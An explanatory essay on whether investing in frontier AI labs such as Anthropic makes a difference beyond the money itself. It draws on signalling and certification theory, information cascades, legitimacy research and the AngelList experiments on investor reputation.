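# What prestigious investors give AI labs besides money: endorsement, further capital and political cover

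## What does the replaceability defence say, and what might it leave out?

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Building and running these models takes very large amounts of computing power. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*, Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing capacity and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and has committed to nearly $900 billion of computing spending with partners including Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind can draw on its parent company's revenue, but OpenAI and Anthropic have relied heavily on outside investors.

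Some people who invest in these labs also believe that advanced AI could do enormous harm, including causing human extinction. Critics ask why they would help pay for the technology. A common answer, known as the replaceability defence, is that an investor makes little or no difference because someone else would have supplied the same money.

The defence is about money, but some investors also bring other things. A prestigious investor is one whose participation others treat as evidence of a lab's quality, safety or standing. Such an investor may add to the lab's legitimacy, meaning the belief among relevant people that its activity is proper and acceptable. Whether the defence works for a prestigious investor depends on what their involvement adds besides money, and on whether the next investor in line would have added it too.

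### How a funding round works

A private company usually raises money in rounds, creating new shares each time and selling them to a group of investors, normally at a single price. Rounds are often named by letter in order (Series A, Series B and so on). One investor, the lead, usually negotiates the price and terms, examines the company's accounts and technology, and buys a large part of the round. The others then decide whether to join on those terms, often after investigating much less themselves.

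Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* describes a Series H round in which Anthropic raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. That valuation is the price of the new shares multiplied by the total number of shares, and it includes the $65 billion raised. Anthropic and the new investors had therefore agreed that the company was worth $900 billion before the investment. The new investors together received 65/965 of the company, or about 6.7%. The next group of investors will take the $965 billion figure as a starting point when they negotiate.

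A company can later sell shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO). Banks collect orders and decide with the company on the price and how many shares each buyer gets. The company may also seek a large early commitment from an anchor investor, hoping that others will then join. If investors ask for more shares than the company is selling, the sale is oversubscribed and some get fewer than they wanted.

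Money from a share sale does not always reach the company. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Cash Pile Tops Amazon And Nvidia Combined After Record IPO* reports that Anthropic sold about $79.4 billion of new shares in its November 2026 IPO, while existing shareholders sold about $1.9 billion of their own and kept the proceeds. Once shares trade on an exchange, nearly every buyer pays a previous owner rather than the company.

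### The defence at its strongest

The replaceability defence is strongest when a share sale is oversubscribed. If one investor refuses its shares, the lab offers them to another whose order it had cut, so its budget hardly changes.

Anthropic's IPO shows how much demand there can be for an AI lab's shares. Investors placed roughly $500 billion of orders for about $81 billion of shares. While the banks were still taking orders, people familiar with the sale told Bloomberg that existing backers would have priority and that some would-be buyers should expect smaller allocations (The Straits Times, *Anthropic's IPO is about six times oversubscribed*). Some investors were already offering parts of their expected allocation to others for a fee. With this much demand, another investor would soon have bought any share that one refused.

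The order book does overstate the number of ready replacements. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders*, points out that such orders are nonbinding and padded. Investors who expect to receive a fraction of what they request have a reason to ask for more than they want. But even if every investor had asked for three times what it wanted, about $167 billion of real demand would have remained, twice the amount on sale.

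Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on the dangers of AI, has made the argument about his own investments. He led Anthropic's Series A round in 2021. In an online comment in 2025, he answered people who ask why he invests in a technology that worries him. His policy, roughly, is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He wrote that "prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds", and that in most alternative histories he can imagine, venture capital firms finance Anthropic from the start, as they did several other companies that came out of OpenAI. He thought Anthropic could have raised as much without him and his fellow investors, perhaps at a better valuation.

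Tallinn added that his giving grows with his wealth. He thinks his philanthropy matters more if AI advances quickly, which is presumably also when shares in AI companies do well. A venture fund that took his place would have supplied the same capital and passed the gains to its own clients. On this view, a worried investor who stays out does not slow AI down and loses the chance to fund safety work with the profits.

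A simple formula expresses the part of the argument that concerns the lab's budget:

**direct effect = amount invested × probability that nobody replaces it**

If an investor puts $20 million into a lab and there is a 90% chance that someone else would have bought the same shares, the direct effect is on average $20 million × 0.10 = $2 million. In nine cases out of ten, the lab would have lost nothing if the investor had refused, and in the tenth it would have gone without the full $20 million.

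The answer depends heavily on the probability that another investor would have provided the money, which nobody can observe. At 99% the direct effect falls to $200,000, and at 50% it rises to $10 million. A record-breaking IPO is also poor evidence of demand in a company's first round, when there may be no other willing investors. Tallinn claims that well-known AI founders are an exception and have willing investors from the beginning. That is plausible, but he is judging events that did not happen and has a stake in the answer.

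Replacement can also be partial. Another investor might take half the shares, arrive six months later, or insist on a lower price, so the founders give up more of the company for the same cash. A defender can account for a partial shortfall by reading the 10% as the share of the money the lab should expect to lose, but delays and worse terms are harder to express that way.

Counting only one lab's budget can also understate the effect of refusing to invest. Suppose the replacement investor would otherwise have put the $20 million into a rival lab. The refusal then leaves the first lab's budget intact and takes $20 million from the rival's, unless the rival finds a replacement too. An investor who cares about the overall pace of AI development should therefore ask where the replacement money comes from, since the $2 million figure may be too low.

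The defence looks stronger still for shares that already trade on an exchange, because the lab receives nothing directly from the purchase. Some people object that buying pushes up the share price a little, which lets the company raise money later on better terms, though even then the effect of one modest buyer is tiny. Others reply that large professional funds have their own view of what a share is worth and will sell to anyone who bids above it, so a small purchase has no lasting effect on the price.

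### The hidden assumption

The formula represents the investor only as an amount of money. If we take the result as the investor's whole counterfactual effect (the difference its participation makes to what happens), we assume that the investor contributes only money and that one investor's money is as good as another's.

Ordinary venture capital offers reasons to doubt this. Saitto, in *How SoftBank's Interest Cost One Startup Other Potential Investors*, reports on Wag, an app for finding dog walkers, which was in talks to raise $100 million. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, would take part only if the round grew to $300 million. Its interest changed the size of the deal and put off other interested firms, including NEA and Kleiner Perkins, which thought this was too much money for the startup. They were reacting to SoftBank's terms rather than its reputation, so the case is not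 evidence about prestige. It does show that investors react to each other, and that replacing one with another can change the rest of the round.

A respected backer might contribute four things besides money:

- Other investors may take the backer's participation as approval and decide to put in money themselves.
- Recruits and customers may take it as a reason to trust the lab with their careers or their data.
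- The price that the backer accepts may become the figure on which later investors build.
- The backer's standing may give the lab political cover, which is protection from regulation, hostile officials or criticism that a lab gains from who its backers are.

People in the industry often take effects like these for granted. When the venture firm Sequoia joined an Anthropic funding round in January 2026, The Next Web (2026) suggested that the deal could draw attention and potentially more capital to AI startups in Europe, even though Sequoia's money was going to Anthropic. The article presents this only as a possibility.

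Such effects matter for the defence because they can be larger than the direct effect. Suppose that in the $20 million case, the investor's name also persuades others to add $15 million. They would have withheld this money if an unknown fund had taken the investor's place, and nobody else would have supplied it. The total effect is then $17 million, but the formula counts only the direct $2 million.

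However, the extra $15 million counts only if the lab had room for it. If the round is already full, more enthusiasm raises the price or leaves more investors disappointed, and the lab may raise no more than it had planned. So when an investor's own money is easy to replace, the investor's name can also bring in less further money. This limit does not apply to the name's effects on recruits, customers and officials, because a long queue of investors does not by itself make them trust the lab. But another respected investor might have reassured them equally well.

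### What different investors could vouch for

Much depends on which investor it is, because people look to different backers for different kinds of assurance.

Financial investors, such as venture capital firms and asset managers, buy shares to earn a return, and they can credibly vouch for a company's commercial prospects. For example, Point Nine, an early-stage venture fund, got the chance to invest in Anthropic when Anthropic bought one of its portfolio companies, Vercept, in early 2026. In *Why We Invested in Anthropic*, the fund says it decided to put in more money because Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, many developers were switching to Anthropic's model Claude, and the fund had seen the models improve in its own use. Another investor could learn something from these reasons, but they are very little help in judging whether Anthropic is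 handling dangerous capabilities with care.

A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund owned by a state, such as Singapore's GIC or the Qatar Investment Authority. Its participation may suggest that the lab has an investor willing to wait for returns and a friendly reception in at least one country. It can also hurt the lab's reputation among people who distrust the government that owns the fund. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, indicated in a leaked memo that the company would seek investment from Gulf states, according to WIRED's *Leaked Memo: Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments After All*. The words "After All" imply that the decision had been in some doubt.

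Strategic partners are companies that invest in a lab and also supply it, buy from it or distribute its products. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* lists seven technology companies that were due to buy $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the IPO: Advanced Micro Devices, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. Firms like these have engineers who can judge a lab's technology, and doing business with the lab gives them a closer view than most shareholders get. They also have reasons to invest other than the return on the shares. Nvidia agreed to buy about $10 billion of the shares, and Anthropic has committed tens of billions of dollars to deals that secure Nvidia's chips. Such a supplier could sensibly buy shares it thought overpriced, so its purchase is weaker evidence of what the lab is worth. A pension fund could replace Nvidia's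 $10 billion but not its chips, although a lab can also buy chips from a company that owns none of its shares.

Safety-minded philanthropists, such as Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, are unusual investors because people know them partly for their concern about AI. Having met the founders, they could vouch that they are careful enough to back, which a venture fund or a chipmaker has little standing to judge. That assurance may be the one that counts for a researcher who shares their fears and is deciding whether to take a job at the lab.

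The assurance is about the founders at the time of the investment, and the backer may have little power over what they do next. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, organised an open letter asking AI developers to pause new research for six months. In an interview for Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, Tallinn said he was disappointed that Anthropic and other labs he had funded did not sign. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company has a policy of not signing petitions.

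## How can an investor's name change what other people do?

A famous investor that backs a frontier lab may have seen the lab's accounts, its unreleased models and its managers at work. A researcher who has seen none of these can treat the investment as a signal, an observable act from which others infer something they cannot see directly. People can also follow an investor without learning much from its choice, and a large commitment can attract supporters even when everyone already agrees about the lab's quality.

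### When backing is evidence

The standard account of signals comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). Employers cannot see how productive an applicant will be, so they look at things like education. Spence showed that education can separate more productive applicants from less productive ones only if the more productive ones can get it with less effort or expense.

In his example, a poor worker produces 1 and a good worker produces 2. Each unit of education costs the poor worker 1, in money and effort, and the good worker half as much. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. With 1.5 units, a poor worker would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 available without education, while a good worker would keep 2 − 0.75 = 1.25. Only good workers get educated, so employers are right to pay educated workers more, even though education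 has not made anyone more productive. If education cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice, and education would not help employers tell them apart.

A lab's claim to be excellent is weak evidence because a bad lab can make the same claim just as easily. Backing from a demanding investor is harder for a bad lab to get, since the investor will look for weaknesses before investing.

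People must also believe the investor. Spence's job applicants are in the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, so in his model signalling costs make their signals believable. He noted that for more prominent participants, a reputation for reliable signalling serves the same purpose. Prestigious investors are in that position because they make many investments and want people to trust the next one.

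Megginson and Weiss (1991), in *Venture Capitalist Certification in Initial Public Offerings*, applied this idea to venture capital. A company's insiders have a reason to hide bad news when they sell shares. Outsiders know this, so they offer a low price to every company, including the good ones. A third party can help through certification, the effect of a reputable party's backing on what outsiders believe about a company's quality. Megginson and Weiss set three conditions for outsiders to believe it:

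- The third party has a reputation that it would lose by vouching for an overpriced company.
- That reputation is worth more than the most it could gain by vouching falsely once.
- Its backing is costly for the company to obtain, and more costly when there is more that outsiders cannot see.

They argued that venture capitalists meet all three conditions. Established firms repeatedly take companies public, and they typically fund less than 1% of the proposals they receive. The firms also expect annual returns of 25% to more than 50%, so founders give up a large share of their company in exchange for funding. Venture capitalists who keep their shares after an IPO give outsiders another reason to believe them, because they pass up the chance to sell at an inflated price.

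To test this, Megginson and Weiss compared 320 venture-backed IPOs from 1983 to 1987 with 320 others, matched by industry and as closely as possible by size. The venture-backed companies sold their shares at prices closer to what the market then paid for them, and their banks charged smaller fees. Ljungqvist argues in *IPO underpricing, wealth losses and the curious role of venture capitalists* that such price differences may not reflect the backers' influence, because some founders have more reason than others to push for a high price and a simple comparison doesn't separate the two effects. Using data from the 1980s and 1990s, Ljungqvist measured how much wealth founders lost through low offer prices and found that venture backing made no difference. Megginson and Weiss's conditions for believable certification are plausible, but it is less clear that venture capitalists' names improved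 IPO prices, even in the market those conditions were written for.

### How much one investor's choice should count

A small example shows how much the first investor's identity can matter. Suppose a lab is as likely to succeed as to fail, and investors put in money if they think success is more likely than not. An expert investor has private evidence that points the right way 80% of the time, while an ordinary investor's evidence does so 60% of the time.

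It is easiest to work in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When someone invests, an onlooker should update as follows:

**new odds = old odds × (chance they would invest if the lab will succeed ÷ chance they would invest if it will fail)**

Suppose the odds that a lab will succeed are 1 to 1. An expert would invest in 80% of labs that will succeed and 20% of labs that will fail. If the expert invests in this lab, the odds become 4 to 1, so its chance of success is 80%.

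A follower with an ordinary investor's evidence now has to decide, and that evidence is unfavorable. Alone, it would put the chance of success at 40%, and the follower would stay out. Here it multiplies the odds by 40/60, or two thirds, which lowers them from 4 to 1 (an 80% chance of success) to about 2.7 to 1 (73%), so the follower invests.

If an ordinary investor had gone first, the odds would have risen only to 1.5 to 1. The follower's bad news would have brought them back to 1 to 1, or 50%, leaving the follower with no reason to prefer investing to staying out. The replaceability defence treats the expert and the ordinary investor as interchangeable when they put in the same sum, but the expert also brings in the follower's money, which the ordinary investor may not do.

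The expert's investment makes less difference when the public already knows a lot. Suppose the lab has fast-growing revenue and a popular product, and public evidence gives odds of 20 to 1 that it will succeed. The expert's investment raises the odds to 80 to 1, which moves the chance of success from about 95% to 99%. Without the expert, a follower with bad news about the lab would have put the chance at 93% and invested anyway. The follower's decision also stays the same when almost everyone expects the lab to fail. At odds of 1 to 20, the expert's investment raises the chance of success from about 5% to 17%, and the follower still stays out.

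Raising a supplier's chance of survival from 95% to 99% cuts its chance of failure from 5% to 1%. That could matter to a customer that buys only from suppliers it is almost certain will survive.

The expert's choice must also depend on what it knows. If it would have invested whatever its evidence showed, the two chances in the formula are equal and the odds do not change. Intermediate cases matter more in practice. Suppose the expert invests regardless of quality half the time, perhaps because it wants to sell the lab chips, and follows its evidence the other half. Overall, it invests in 90% of the labs that will succeed and 60% of those that will fail, so its investment raises the odds by a factor of 1.5, the same as an ordinary investor's would.

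### Why a crowd may know no more than its leader

The follower in the example would have invested whether its news was good or bad. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models what happens next when people decide one after another and see what earlier people chose, but not what they knew. The next investor realises that the follower would have invested either way, so it learns nothing from the follower's choice. It is therefore in the same position as the follower was, and also invests. The result is an information cascade, in which people follow earlier choices and disregard their own information.

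In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, if the best-informed person goes first, everyone else copies them. A hundred investors could back the lab on one expert's evidence, and the group would be right 80% of the time, the same as the expert alone. The researchers acknowledge that such complete influence is often unrealistic, and that under more general assumptions the first person would instead have disproportionate influence.

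Cascades can start without any expert. In the basic version of the model, everyone has equally good evidence and undecided people flip a coin. If the first two people invest, everyone after them does too. If each person's evidence is right 60% of the time, the model implies that the crowd ends up with the wrong choice about 37% of the time. If 21 such investors shared their evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong only about 17% of the time. A long list of backers can therefore look like much more evidence than it is.

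These cascades are also fragile, because new public information only has to outweigh what the first few people knew. In the example with the expert, three pieces of public bad news, each as reliable as an ordinary investor's evidence, would make followers use their own judgement again, even if hundreds had already invested. The paper describes a New Mexico village where the share of growers using a high-yield hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. By 1949 it was 3%, because the villagers had decided the corn tasted worse.

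Funding rounds differ from the model in ways that should weaken cascades. Investors can ask each other why they invested. The model also holds the cost of joining fixed, while the price of a popular lab's shares rises. An investor who was willing to follow the expert at a $1 billion valuation may want to recheck the evidence at $5 billion.

### When investors need each other

Later investors may care about earlier ones not only because of what they might know, but also because the lab needs money from both. Bikhchandani and colleagues treat this second reason as a separate cause of conformity, in which people gain more from a choice when others make it too.

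Suppose a lab needs $100 million to train a model good enough to sell, and it asks ten investors, who all think the lab is good, for $10 million each. If the lab raises the full sum, each $10 million will return $15 million on average. If it raises less, it will run out of money before it has a product, and the investors will lose everything. Each investor should therefore join only if the lab has more than a two-thirds chance of raising the full sum. They will all join if they expect one another to, but if they expect one another to hold back, the lab will go unfunded even though they all think it is good.

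An anchor investor can solve this problem. If it commits $60 million, the lab needs only four of the ten other investors. Each of the ten then has much less reason to fear that too few will invest, even though nobody has learned anything new about the lab.

In principle, the anchor could be an unknown company, as long as people believed it would pay. Its reputation matters mainly because it makes the promise credible. This supports the replaceability defence, because any investor with enough money and a credible promise could fill the role. But few investors can commit 60% of a very large round, so size alone may make an anchor hard to replace.

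Contracts can also partly replace an anchor investor. For example, investors could agree that nobody pays unless the round reaches $100 million. That protects them if this round falls short, but not if the lab fails to raise the next one. Frontier labs have needed more money for each generation of models, so this risk recurs. Staff and customers face a similar risk and usually have no such contract. A researcher may be reluctant to leave a secure job for a lab that could close within a year, so a large sum announced at the start, such as the $1 billion in pledges OpenAI announced in 2015, may reassure recruits as well as investors.

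Conformity of this kind becomes harder to break as more people join, but additional followers don't strengthen a cascade. If a lab's supporters leave after mildly bad news, they were probably copying each other. If they stay, they may be relying on each other, or they may have good evidence of their own.

### How an activity comes to seem proper

Someone can be sure that a lab will succeed and still think it wrong to work there. Sociologists who study legitimacy consider such moral judgements as well as judgements of competence. Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, distinguishes three forms of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy comes from the audience's self-interest, as when a customer approves of a lab because its model is useful. Moral legitimacy comes from the belief that what the organisation does is right. An organisation has cognitive legitimacy when people understand what it does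 and take it for granted.

*Organizational Legitimacy*, a review of later research by Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016), lists investors among those who can confer legitimacy. It distinguishes organisations that people have examined and found proper from those that people accept without examining them. For example, shoppers may buy from an old food company without questioning its legitimacy, while government inspectors accept it only after regular checks. The company's position is more secure with the shoppers because they aren't scrutinising it. A respected backer could help a lab in both ways, by reassuring people who have doubts about it or by making others less likely to raise any.

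New industries have the most to gain from a prestigious investor's endorsement. *Fools Rush In* (Aldrich and Fiol, 1994) argues that the usual difficulties of a new organisation are especially severe when its industry is also new, because the founders have few precedents to point to and people may neither understand the activity nor be sure that it follows accepted rules. The argument is plausible but largely theoretical, and AcaWiki's summary points out that the article contains no new data. *Beyond survival* (Zimmerman and Zeitz, 2002) describes legitimacy as a resource for gaining other resources, so approval can also bring practical help.

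An investor may also make labs it doesn't fund seem more legitimate. If successful technology investors back one company that is trying to build human-level AI, the aim may look less eccentric, and its rivals may find it easier to hire and raise money too. This effect is very hard to measure because many other things make a technology seem normal, including products that people use every day.

Recent experiments support the idea that others' approval can affect how people judge an organisation. *Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy* (Thaler, Sievert and colleagues, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 1,866 responses in Germany. Participants judged organisations that ran a public consultation or a COVID-19 testing and vaccination facility. The experiments varied whether authorities supported or criticised the organisation and how much support it had from peers. Strong peer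 support led to more favourable judgements than weak support. Approval from authorities made no discernible difference, but their criticism outweighed strong peer support. The most consistent influence was whether participants thought this type of organisation, public or private, was suited to the task. Neither experiment involved investors, but the results suggest that a respected backer may do little to improve people's opinion of a lab if they think private companies should not be building the technology.

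### Where the effects should be largest

If investors' names work mainly as evidence, they should matter most in a lab's early years, when outsiders have little other evidence. For the same reason, Megginson and Weiss expected certification to be most valuable to young, fast-growing companies that spend heavily on research. Aldrich and Fiol's argument about legitimacy supports the same conclusion for both new companies and new industries.

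Uncertainty about a company's prospects should matter separately from its age. An old company with an untested technology may need a respected backer more than a young one whose product already sells well. *Venture Capitalist Certification of IPOs* (2005) offers some support. It links venture capitalists, particularly the better ones, to lower costs of going public, but finds that lower-quality ones played a certifying role only for penny stocks, very cheap shares that outsiders know little about.

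The effect should also be larger on people who know less. Suppose the follower in the earlier example had evidence that was right 85% of the time, better than the expert's. If that evidence were unfavourable, the follower would put the chance of success at 41% even after the expert had invested, and would stay out. A specialist AI investor should therefore be less influenced by a famous name than a recruit or a customer would be. But the name can only influence people who recognise it, and Tallinn's backing may mean nothing to a hospital that is choosing software. Researchers have tested some of these predictions with experiments on AngelList, a website where startups look for investors and staff.

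Even a well-known lab could need an anchor investor to coordinate a very large round, because other investors who are confident in its product may doubt that it can raise enough. So if other investors follow a backer into a late round, that alone does not show that the backer's name changed their opinion of the lab.

### Vouching for returns and vouching for safety

The example defined success as a good investment, but a lab can be an excellent investment and still handle dangerous technology carelessly. Spence made the underlying point about hiring, where the cost of a signal can be correlated with one kind of ability and not another, so the same signal may be informative for some jobs and useless for others.

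Suppose that half of AI labs are careful and half are careless, and that an investor chooses among them on commercial grounds unrelated to care. A lab it backs still has a 50% chance of being careful. If the investor prefers labs that release products quickly, it might back 40% of the careful labs and 60% of the careless ones. A lab it backs would then have a 40% chance of being careful. An onlooker who knows that this investor is right about profits 80% of the time, and assumes the same about safety, will put the chance at 80%.

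Megginson and Weiss's conditions are also much harder to meet when an investor vouches for a lab's safety. In their theory, venture capitalists certify that the offer price reflects what insiders know. An investor who backs a reckless but profitable lab may lose little standing with the pension funds that supply its money. The gain from vouching falsely can also be very large. At the price of Anthropic's Series H round, a 1% stake was worth nearly $10 billion, and few investors' reputations are worth that much. Keeping the shares makes an investor's opinion of the price more believable, but it also gives the investor a financial reason to play down safety problems that could hurt the company.

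People can easily confuse the two kinds of approval. Reports of a funding round usually name the investors and the amounts, and readers have to guess why the investors took part. Bikhchandani and colleagues quote the psychologist Albert Bandura, who observed that people who are unsure whom to copy rely on cues such as "symbols of socioeconomic success". A very rich investor has plenty of these, whether or not it knows anything about AI safety.

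Even safety-minded backers may invest in a lab for different reasons. One may think the lab is safe. Another may think it is dangerous but better than its competitors, or may want the profits to pay for safety research, as Tallinn does. A recruit who sees only the backer's name could take any of these investments as a sign that the lab is safe.

People are also slower to learn from experience that they were wrong about safety. In Spence's model, employers eventually find out how productive their workers are and adjust what they pay. Investors likewise find out within some years whether a famous fund's companies made money. But a careless lab can go a long time without a serious accident, and meanwhile people who trusted it because of its backers will see nothing to change their minds.

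## What do experiments and startup data show about investors' reputations?

Two experiments on AngelList gave seemingly conflicting results about how much an investor's name matters. In one, job seekers applied to startups more often when they could see that a top venture firm had invested. In the other, potential investors who learned that a startup already had notable backers showed no clear increase in interest.

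### Job seekers and the investor badge

*Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors' Reputation?* (Bernstein, Mehta and colleagues, 2022) analyses a test that AngelList ran on its jobs site in early 2020. The site had started putting small badges on some search results. If any of 23 leading venture firms had funded a startup, the badge mentioned a famous company the same firm had backed. Startups funded by Kleiner Perkins, for example, carried the words "Same Investor as Amazon", and users who hovered over the badge saw the venture firm's name. A separate badge marked startups that had raised money in the previous six months.

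AngelList randomly chose which users would see each kind of badge. About half saw the investor badge on every startup that qualified for it, and the rest never saw it. All the badges were accurate. Because the researchers could compare how people reacted to the same startup with and without the badge, the results can't simply reflect famous investors choosing better startups. The sample had 8,187 users in the United States, whose searches brought up about 17,000 startups.

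The badge made users 26% more likely to click for more information, 35% more likely to begin an application and 67% more likely to submit one. The underlying rates were low because people scroll past most search results. The badge added about three applications for every 1,000 times a startup appeared, compared with an average of roughly four.

The badge for recent funding made no significant difference, which suggests that people weren't just clicking on anything with a badge. This also bears on the replaceability defence, because if an unknown fund had taken Kleiner Perkins's place in a startup's latest round, the startup would still have earned the "Recently Funded" badge, but not the one that attracted applicants.

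The effect was larger for young companies, as signaling theory predicts. The investor badge raised the chance of a click by 0.94 percentage points for startups that had not yet raised a Series B round, and by 0.33 points for those that had.

The results fit less well with the theory's further suggestion that a famous name should sway the least informed people most. Experienced applicants responded about as strongly as inexperienced ones, and graduates of top universities about as strongly as everyone else. Users in San Francisco, New York and Boston responded more strongly than users elsewhere, perhaps because they knew more about venture capital and recognised the names.

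Some users might have thought that "Same Investor as Amazon" meant that Amazon owned part of the startup, but when the researchers showed an example to 300 people in an online survey, 92% understood it correctly. Four venture firms shared the badge "Same Investor as Facebook". Users' response to a shared badge varied with the venture firm behind it, which suggests that some users looked at the firm's name as well as the famous company's.

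The experiment does not show why the name attracted applicants. They may have trusted the venture firm to pick good companies, which would be certification in the sense of the previous section. They may instead have expected the firm to help the startup succeed, or thought the job would look good on a CV.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. Some users must already have known who had funded a startup and learned nothing from the badge, so the experiment may understate how much they cared. But the badge also showed the investor to people who might never have looked it up. Outside the experiment, a startup has to draw attention to its famous backer, so the effect may be smaller there.

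### Investors and the featured emails

In *Attracting Early-Stage Investors*, Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws (2017) tested what makes investors interested in a startup. One possibility was that investors follow earlier investors, as in an information cascade.

AngelList regularly emailed investors about startups that were raising money. Each email described the business, how much it wanted to raise and how much it had raised so far. It could also describe the founding team, the current investors and the startup's "traction", such as revenue or user growth. AngelList included each of these categories only if the details were impressive enough. In the summer of 2013, the researchers randomly hid some of the categories that had qualified, so different investors received different versions of an email about the same startup.

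A working-paper version, Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws (2014), reports that 4,494 investors received 16,981 emails about 21 startups in the experiment. When investors opened an email, they clicked through to the startup's profile 16.5% of the time. Details of the founding team raised that rate by 2.2 percentage points, or about 13%. Details of current investors raised it by 1.0 point and details of traction by 1.6 points, but neither increase was statistically significant.

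Existing backers may still have had an effect. The estimate for them is almost half as large as the one for the team, and an experiment with only 21 startups could easily miss a modest effect. But an increase of 1.0 percentage point on a base of 16.5% is about 6%, far below any of the increases among job seekers.

The average also combines two groups that responded differently. About 18% of the investors had never made an investment, and they responded to all three categories, while the more experienced investors responded only to the team. Experienced investors may have learned that a startup's current backers are a poor guide to its future. Alternatively, beginners may doubt their own ability to judge founders and so reasonably give more weight to what others have done.

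### How both results can hold

The job seekers and the investors had very different experience of judging startups. Among the investors who opened at least one email, 82% had invested before, typically in eight companies, and 60% had founded a company. A programmer with ten years' experience may still have little idea which startups will survive. That could explain why experienced job seekers still cared about the investor's name while experienced investors did not.

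The investors probably differed in fame as well. AngelList gave the badge only to startups with money from at least one of 23 firms, all among the best known in venture capital. The startups in the emails were tiny. They typically sought $1.3 million, and only about half had raised money before. Their investors had passed AngelList's test for being mentioned, but many may have been much less famous than Kleiner Perkins.

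Notable backers drew a smaller response in the emails to investors than in the badges shown to job seekers, even though the emails presented a starker contrast and should have produced the larger response. Investors knew that AngelList left out unimpressive details, so they could infer from an email with nothing about current investors that the startup had no notable ones. Job seekers without the badge feature never saw the badge on any startup, so they could infer nothing from its absence. The emails therefore compared notable backers with apparently unimpressive ones, while the badges compared top backers with whatever job seekers would otherwise have assumed.

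The emails also tested only the first stage of an investor's decision, which Bernstein called "the initial filtering process" in an interview (Zimmerman 2015, *Shai Bernstein*). He said that early-stage investors might see 1,000 business plans a year, narrow them down to 50 meetings and invest in perhaps two companies. An investor who clicked could then look up the startup's backers on its profile, and might give them more weight before committing any money.

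### What clicks and applications leave out

Neither experiment measured how an investor's name changed the number of people who joined or invested in a startup. AngelList could see whether a startup asked to be introduced to an applicant, but not whether it hired them. Startups were about as willing to meet applicants who had seen the badge as those who had not, so the extra applicants do not seem to have been worse.

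However, a startup that gets 67% more applications may not make 67% more hires. Suppose it has one vacancy, and each applicant has a 2% chance of being someone it would hire and who would accept. With 40 applicants, it has about a 55% chance of filling the post. With 67 applicants, the chance is about 74%, which is about a third higher.

Interested investors were less likely to act. About 3% of their clicks led to an investment that AngelList knew of. AngelList estimated that half of investments went unreported, so the true figure may have been nearer 6%. The researchers could not test whether the hidden details affected these investments, because everyone who clicked could then see the full profile.

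If a famous investor's name draws an engineer from one AI company to another, the new employer gains at the other's expense, and the number of people working on AI stays the same. The name has a larger effect on the field if it draws in people who would otherwise have worked on something else. The job-seeker experiment compared interest in particular startups, so it cannot show which of these happened.

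### When good investors choose good companies

Without an experiment, researchers usually have to compare companies that different investors chose to back. Good investors tend to choose good companies, which may do better even if the investor's name adds nothing.

For example, imagine 100 startups, of which 20 are strong and have a 50% chance of success, and 80 are weak and have a 10% chance. If a skilled investor backs eight strong startups and two weak ones, on average 42% of its companies will succeed, compared with about 15% of the rest. Its companies do almost three times as well, even though its name and advice have no effect in this example. Researchers can try to correct for this by comparing startups of the same age and size, but they cannot correct for things that the investor saw and they did not.

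The email experiment suggests how much this can matter. When Bernstein and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the emails AngelList would normally have sent, with nothing hidden, the apparent effect of the team rose from 2.2 to 4.6 percentage points, and that of traction from 1.6 to 3.7. Startups with impressive founders probably also had better ideas, so without randomisation the estimated effect of the team included some of the effect of those ideas.

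This problem applies to one of the best-known studies of reputable partners, *Interorganizational Endorsements and the Performance of Entrepreneurial Ventures* (Stuart, Hoang and Hybels, 1999). According to Chicago Booth's *Building a Name*, the study covered 301 venture-backed biotechnology companies. Those with more prestigious partners went public sooner and at higher valuations, and the partners mattered more when outsiders knew less about the company.

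Two of the companies illustrate the difference. Invitron was less than three years old when it went public, and the chemical company Monsanto owned a stake in it. Cytogen was six and had a similarly respected shareholder, American Cyanamid. The researchers' statistical model predicted that the partnership with Monsanto would raise Invitron's market value by 91%, while the one with American Cyanamid would raise Cytogen's by less than 1%. Nobody observed what either company would have been worth without its partner.

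We would expect this contrast if the partners' names worked as evidence, but there are other explanations. A young company may gain more from a large partner's practical help, such as its sales force or its experience of getting drugs approved. A large company may also back a very young one only if the young company has found something exceptional in the laboratory. Frontier labs' strategic partners present the same difficulty, because they supply chips and computing power as well as their names.

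### What founders will pay for a reputable investor

*What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation?* (Hsu, 2004) compared offers made to the same startup, so differences in quality between startups could not explain the results. Hsu surveyed startups that had applied to a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and asked about every offer they had received in their first professional funding round. Fifty-one of the startups had received more than one offer, and these startups had 148 offers between them.

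Only 43% of these startups took the offer with the highest valuation. Hsu counted an investor as reputable if it had made more deals in the startup's industry than the typical investor in the sample. The odds that founders would accept an offer were about three times as high if it came from a reputable investor, even though these investors offered valuations 10–14% lower.

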